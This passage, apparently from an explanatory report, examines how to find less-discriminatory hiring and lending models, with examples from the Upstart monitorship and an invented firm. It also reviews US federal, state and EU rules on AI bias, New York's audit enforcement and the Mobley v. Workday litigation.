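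$$U^* = 1-\min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+},\frac{\lambda n_B}{n_-}\right)(p_A-p_B)$$

Here n is the number of people in each group or with each label (+ for good, − for bad), and p is a group's base rate.

For the invented firm, with λ = 1, the limit is 0.88. The firm could reach it by selecting all 320 people marked "suitable" plus another 80 Bs, which would give both groups a selection rate of 40%. The original model in the table has a utility of 0.71, so its gap is not an unavoidable result of the managers' marks. But the proof allows any set of decisions, including ones that no model could make from the available features. Laufer and colleagues therefore caution that it does not guarantee a usable alternative.

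Finding the least discriminatory model has been proved to be NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a model very close to the best one, so the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak reason not to look for a fairer one.

A claimant could also cheat by designing a model to look good on known data. For example, a rule that selected only the people with a good label in the old records, but every applicant in the new ones, would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap between groups on the new data, yet be useless to the firm. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative is reasonably likely to perform on new people.

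In one experiment, researchers trained thousands of variants of standard models by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. They then repeatedly compared up to 100 variants, chose the one with the smallest gap and tested it on new data. In the Adult data, this reduced the gap by an average of 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also gained utility, while logistic regression lost some. In the much smaller German credit dataset, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

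The random-forest searches in the Adult data picked the variant that turned out to be fairest only 30–37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith may therefore reject a model that later proves fairer, so Laufer and colleagues warn against automatically punishing firms that reject such a model.

### Searching without the firm's full data

Applicants usually have to prove that a fairer alternative exists, but they rarely have the data or computing power to train a rival to a large commercial model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating what such a rival could achieve instead of building it. The applicant trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve to their best combinations of performance and fairness, and uses a formula to extrapolate the curve to a model the size of the one in dispute. If the firm's model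 falls well short of the extrapolated curve, a fairer model with similar performance should be possible.

The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the firm's model is and how much data it was trained on. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data, where it held even when some of their assumptions were violated. A court would probably want to see it work on real hiring or lending models.

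### The search at Upstart

One of the few public examples of an outside search for a fairer model involves Upstart, a US lending platform. Its model considers borrowers' education, which the Student Borrower Protection Center warned could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending for discrimination.

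Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) compared approval rates without controlling for creditworthiness, because a fairer model might exist even if every feature was legitimate. Black applicants' impact ratio was below 0.9, the monitor's threshold for investigating further. The monitor found no individual feature that predicted default solely or largely because it revealed someone's race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out that combinations of features inside the model did.

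The monitor then tried many combinations of features and training settings. It ruled out alternatives that created substantial new gaps for other groups or predicted risk much less accurately for one of them. The search found an alternative that would probably have worked, but Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended repeating the search on the new model.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy the company should be willing to lose. The model's average error varied between samples of data, with a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's scale. The monitor proposed accepting any alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the original's. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This suggests that small differences in accuracy may not last, but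 the evidence is limited because the monitor used a simplified version of Upstart's model and relied partly on the later data to choose which features to remove.

When Upstart updates its model, it compares the old and new versions on the same samples, which is a more sensitive test. If an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every sample, the alternative is reliably worse, even if both models' errors vary by 10 points between samples. The monitor responds that even a reliable difference can be too small to matter to the business. Someone still has to decide how large a measured loss is acceptable.

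Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this one, saying it would compromise accuracy too much. The monitor warned that lenders may rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative if it has to match the original's measured accuracy exactly. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not validate that claim. Both sides had repayment records only for people Upstart had approved.

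### Three repairs for the same model

Dropping proxies makes it harder for a model to apply past bias to one group, but leaves wrong labels in place. Adding a constraint during training limits the gap in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, but does not identify the people who were misjudged in the record. Changing the target corrects the labels at their source, but the firm needs a better measure to use instead.

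Suppose the invented firm's model copies its managers' marks exactly, and the firm tries each repair separately. Dropping proxies leaves only the skills test, which every qualified person passes, and the firm selects everyone who passes. The constraint requires equal selection rates, which the firm achieves by adding 80 Bs chosen at random from those marked "unsuitable". For the new target, the firm trains the model on correct labels, which the features are good enough to predict.

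| Repair | As selected | Bs selected | Qualified Bs selected | Accuracy by the managers' marks | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 120 | 120 | 100% | 92% |
| Drop proxies | 200 | 200 | 200 | 92% | 100% |
| Constrain the gap | 200 | 200 | About 137 | 92% | About 87% |
| Change the target | 200 | 200 | 200 | 92% | 100% |

Every repair lowers accuracy by 8 points when measured against the managers' marks. Two of the repairs actually make the model perfect, and the third makes it less accurate than before. The marks can't be used to tell the repairs apart, because all 80 additional Bs count as mistakes under them.

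Dropping proxies works here only because the skills test is so good, and it could make predictions worse if the removed features also carried relevant information. A constraint can lead to better choices if the remaining features indicate who is qualified. Requiring equal true positive rates instead of equal selection rates would change nothing here, because the copying model already meets that requirement when judged by the managers' marks. None of the three repairs adds information to a thin file. Adding it usually means collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, which Cooper and Abrams criticise for increasing the surveillance of people whom institutions already watch more closely.

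Cooper and Abrams also object to the common idea that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. If the labels contain past discrimination, a prediction that differs from them is sometimes correct, and some or all of the apparent loss in accuracy may come from errors in the labels. In lending, where repayment is a more reliable label than a manager's opinion, more of the measured loss is likely to be real. But a firm that allowed accuracy to fall by no more than 5 points, measured against the invented managers' marks, would reject all three repairs, including the two that would have corrected every mistake.

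## What the law requires and what outside auditors can see

Relman Colfax could examine Upstart's model because Upstart had agreed to a monitor. Few companies sign such agreements, and no US federal statute requires an employer or lender to commission an outside bias audit. The main federal pressure to test has come from disparate-impact liability, which gives companies a reason to look for gaps between groups before someone sues over them. Since April 2025 the federal government has been dismantling its own enforcement of that liability.

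### Federal law since April 2025

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs, which kept out Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and it could not show that these requirements were related to the work. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law by amending Title VII in 1991, and that courts have also recognised it in housing and credit.

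On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, the order directed agencies including the Justice Department, the EEOC and the CFPB to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift orders already won on this theory.

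An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue under Title VII, but they have lost the EEOC's support. The agency had backed the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on AI hiring tools, and had cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC later deleted that guidance. In 2026 the agency also moved to rescind the 1978 guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule.

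The change in lending went further, because the CFPB rewrote the rule itself. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing it. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and on 22 April 2026 adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, and its effective date was set as 21 July 2026.

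Suppose a lender approved everyone north of the river and refused everyone south of it, as the invented firm's address model did. Under the old rule, a refused applicant from group B could point to the gap in approval rates, and the lender would have had to justify using addresses. The applicant now has to show that the lender meant to treat group B differently, which is hard to prove when software chose address as a predictor from data on past loans.

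The new rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, and states can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Courts also ultimately decide what the credit statute means. On 27 May 2026, four organisations challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they argued that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. They did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect.

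Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are firms that lenders hire to test their compliance with fair-lending law. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* includes such firms among those the rule would affect. Both firms have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their lawsuit also suggests that they expect lenders to buy fewer tests once the liability is gone.

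### The argument over disparate impact

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) describes disparate impact as the theory that different outcomes indicate unlawful discrimination, even without intent. On this view, the doctrine forces employers to balance their results by race, which violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The worry has some basis. A firm whose model selects exactly the qualified people can still have an impact ratio of 0.6, and the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit may be to pick more people at random from the group selected less often.

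But the gap alone would not make that firm lose the case, because the firm could show that its model serves a legitimate business need. NCLC adds that the CFPB's new reading of the credit statute contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations.

A standard based on intent also works poorly for statistical models, because a developer can build other people's prejudice into a model without knowing it. If only intent counted, applicants rejected by the invented firm's managers would have a claim, but applicants rejected by the model for the same underlying reason might not.

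The constitutional objection is strongest against remedies that use race directly, such as a separate cutoff for each group, and much weaker against dropping applicants' addresses when they have nothing to do with ability, since every applicant then faces the same rule. Disparate-impact law does not reliably protect against biased labels, because an employer can defend a model that copies prejudiced ratings by showing that it predicts those ratings well.

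### What states require

States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government, though most of their rules stop short of requiring an audit.

| Rule | In force from | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Independent bias audit every year, a published summary, and notice to candidates |
| California's employment regulations | October 2025 | Apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools, and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years |
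| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Bars AI that has a discriminatory effect, bars ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires notice |
| Connecticut SB 5 | October 2026 | Bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims |

Illinois made its changes by amending its Human Rights Act, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the amendment among the main recent developments for employers. The ban on ZIP codes would stop the crudest version of the invented firm's address model. It would not stop a model that inferred the same information from schools and first jobs, although the broader ban on discriminatory effects might. How the ban applies to an employer that uses a ZIP code to estimate commuting distance is less clear.

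California's regulations encourage anti-bias testing but don't require it. In a discrimination case, both sides can use evidence of such testing, or the lack of it, and the quality, date and results of the tests all matter. The requirement that employers keep records for four years may prove as useful, because an auditor cannot reconstruct a tool's decisions after the employer has deleted the records.

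Connecticut's provision stops an employer from blaming the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required yearly impact assessments for tools used in hiring and lending. The legislature postponed it and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189.

### The EU's duty to examine data

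The EU's AI Act regulates the data used to develop AI systems as well as the systems' results. Most AI systems that employers use to recruit or promote people, or that lenders use to assess an individual's creditworthiness, count as high-risk under the Act. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative.

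These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit tools, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. Even then, the duties may not cover many credit scorecards, because it is unclear whether plain logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

Article 10 addresses the right problem, but a developer who examines the data thoroughly may still not be able to tell whether the labels are biased, as in the example of the invented firm. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that correcting the labels would often help more than making the data representative.

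The EU AI Act does not require an outside auditor for hiring and credit tools. Developers assess their own compliance and write the technical documentation. Public authorities can demand that documentation and the datasets, but rejected applicants cannot, so a European regulator could eventually see far more than the public does.

### How New York enforced its audit law

New York City's law is the oldest of the rules in the table, so it offers the best evidence of how mandatory audits work in practice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, which covers what the department calls automated employment decision tools. According to DLA Piper, a tool counts as one if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters consider the scores alongside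 everything else can decide that the law does not apply to it, and outsiders cannot easily check whether that is correct.

The employer or the vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. An auditor that meets these rules still faces commercial pressure, because it may not get next year's contract if its results are unwelcome.

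In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement system ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has fully investigated. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

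The 32 companies came from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified them as having published audits, so the city had checked employers that had at least tried to comply. The comparison of one with 17 shows how weak the city's review was, but it doesn't indicate how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and few complaints arrived. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about these tools never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A working phone line still wouldn't solve the harder problem that rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software scored their applications.

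The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

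Those choices leave the largest gap open. An employer that posts nothing and attracts no complaint has little reason to fear the penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Since the audit, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence, but it does not strengthen the duty to audit.

### What the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday allege

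Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its recruiting software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected each time. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), which draws on Reuters, adds that some rejections allegedly came within hours.

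The plaintiffs describe two of the ways past records can disadvantage a group. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), they allege that the algorithms behind one tool were "only trained on incumbent employees". They also allege that the tool could detect an employer's dislike of candidates from a protected group and recommend fewer of them.

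Workday disputes the allegation about workforce data. At a hearing, it said that this tool, the Assessment Connector, only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, but the court noted that Workday had introduced no evidence for this.

The plaintiffs also allege discrimination through a proxy. They argue that Mobley's résumé could have signalled his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's listed qualifications with those the employer wants, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. This approach, known as fairness through unawareness, does not rule out a proxy. Only a test of Workday's own tools could show how they treat the college. It may not have counted against Mobley, since the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants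 linked to Black colleges.

### What the court has decided so far

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed because Workday's software allegedly takes part in decisions that employers have handed over to it. On 16 May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 to join together in an age claim. The test at that stage is roughly whether the allegations are plausible. She reasoned that the main question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, would have the same answer for everyone in the group.

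HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Lin held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

In June, Lin let claims under California law go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. The ruling could matter well beyond this case, because it would apply California's discrimination law to applicants in states with weaker rules. Lin also let a claim proceed that the software filters people out by "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, which illness or disability can cause. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

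### What the plaintiffs have been able to see

An expert testing for disparate impact would want a list of applicants for each job, with their scores, outcomes and protected groups. The sample would be large enough. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024. About 110,000 applicants, half from each group, would be enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 10% and 9.5%, by the formula in the section on selection rates.

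The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such data. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Parties have to produce only what they control, and Workday's contracts make each customer the owner of its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some customers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should ask Workday for the records. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work the problem out.

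She also refused to order the release of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney–client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege.

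Workday can therefore keep telling the public that it tests its tools without releasing the results. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The statement may be true, but no outsider can check it. One reasonable argument for the privilege is that companies might not test at all if a bad result could become the other side's best evidence. But the privilege also means that the public is least likely to see the most informative tests, which are run by people with full access to the model. Maatman and his co-authors already advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction.

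Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. The reports may show what the company knew about disparities. But the standard workforce report, the EEO-1, only gives the number of employees by job category, race and sex. It does not include age or any data on rejected applicants.

### Workday's reply

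On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for a class action and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the disputed decisions. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If Workday is right, there is no single tool to test, and an average over all employers could mislead, as pooled figures from different jobs can.

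Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Its strongest point is that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years on résumés, with the kinds of error that affect estimates of race. Until somebody does such an analysis, the main question that Lin identified in 2025 has no statistical answer.

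Workday also argues that, in the plaintiffs' own declarations, 112 employers that had enabled one of the features produced the same outcomes, rejection or silence, as nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. If a tool cut someone's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, that person would expect 98 failures in 100 applications instead of 96, and a list of failures would look much the same. Comparing the two sets of employers is a good idea, but it requires success rates for many applicants of known age.

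Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, and few people could afford to pay for an expert, or for a dispute over data with hundreds of employers, to challenge a single rejected application.
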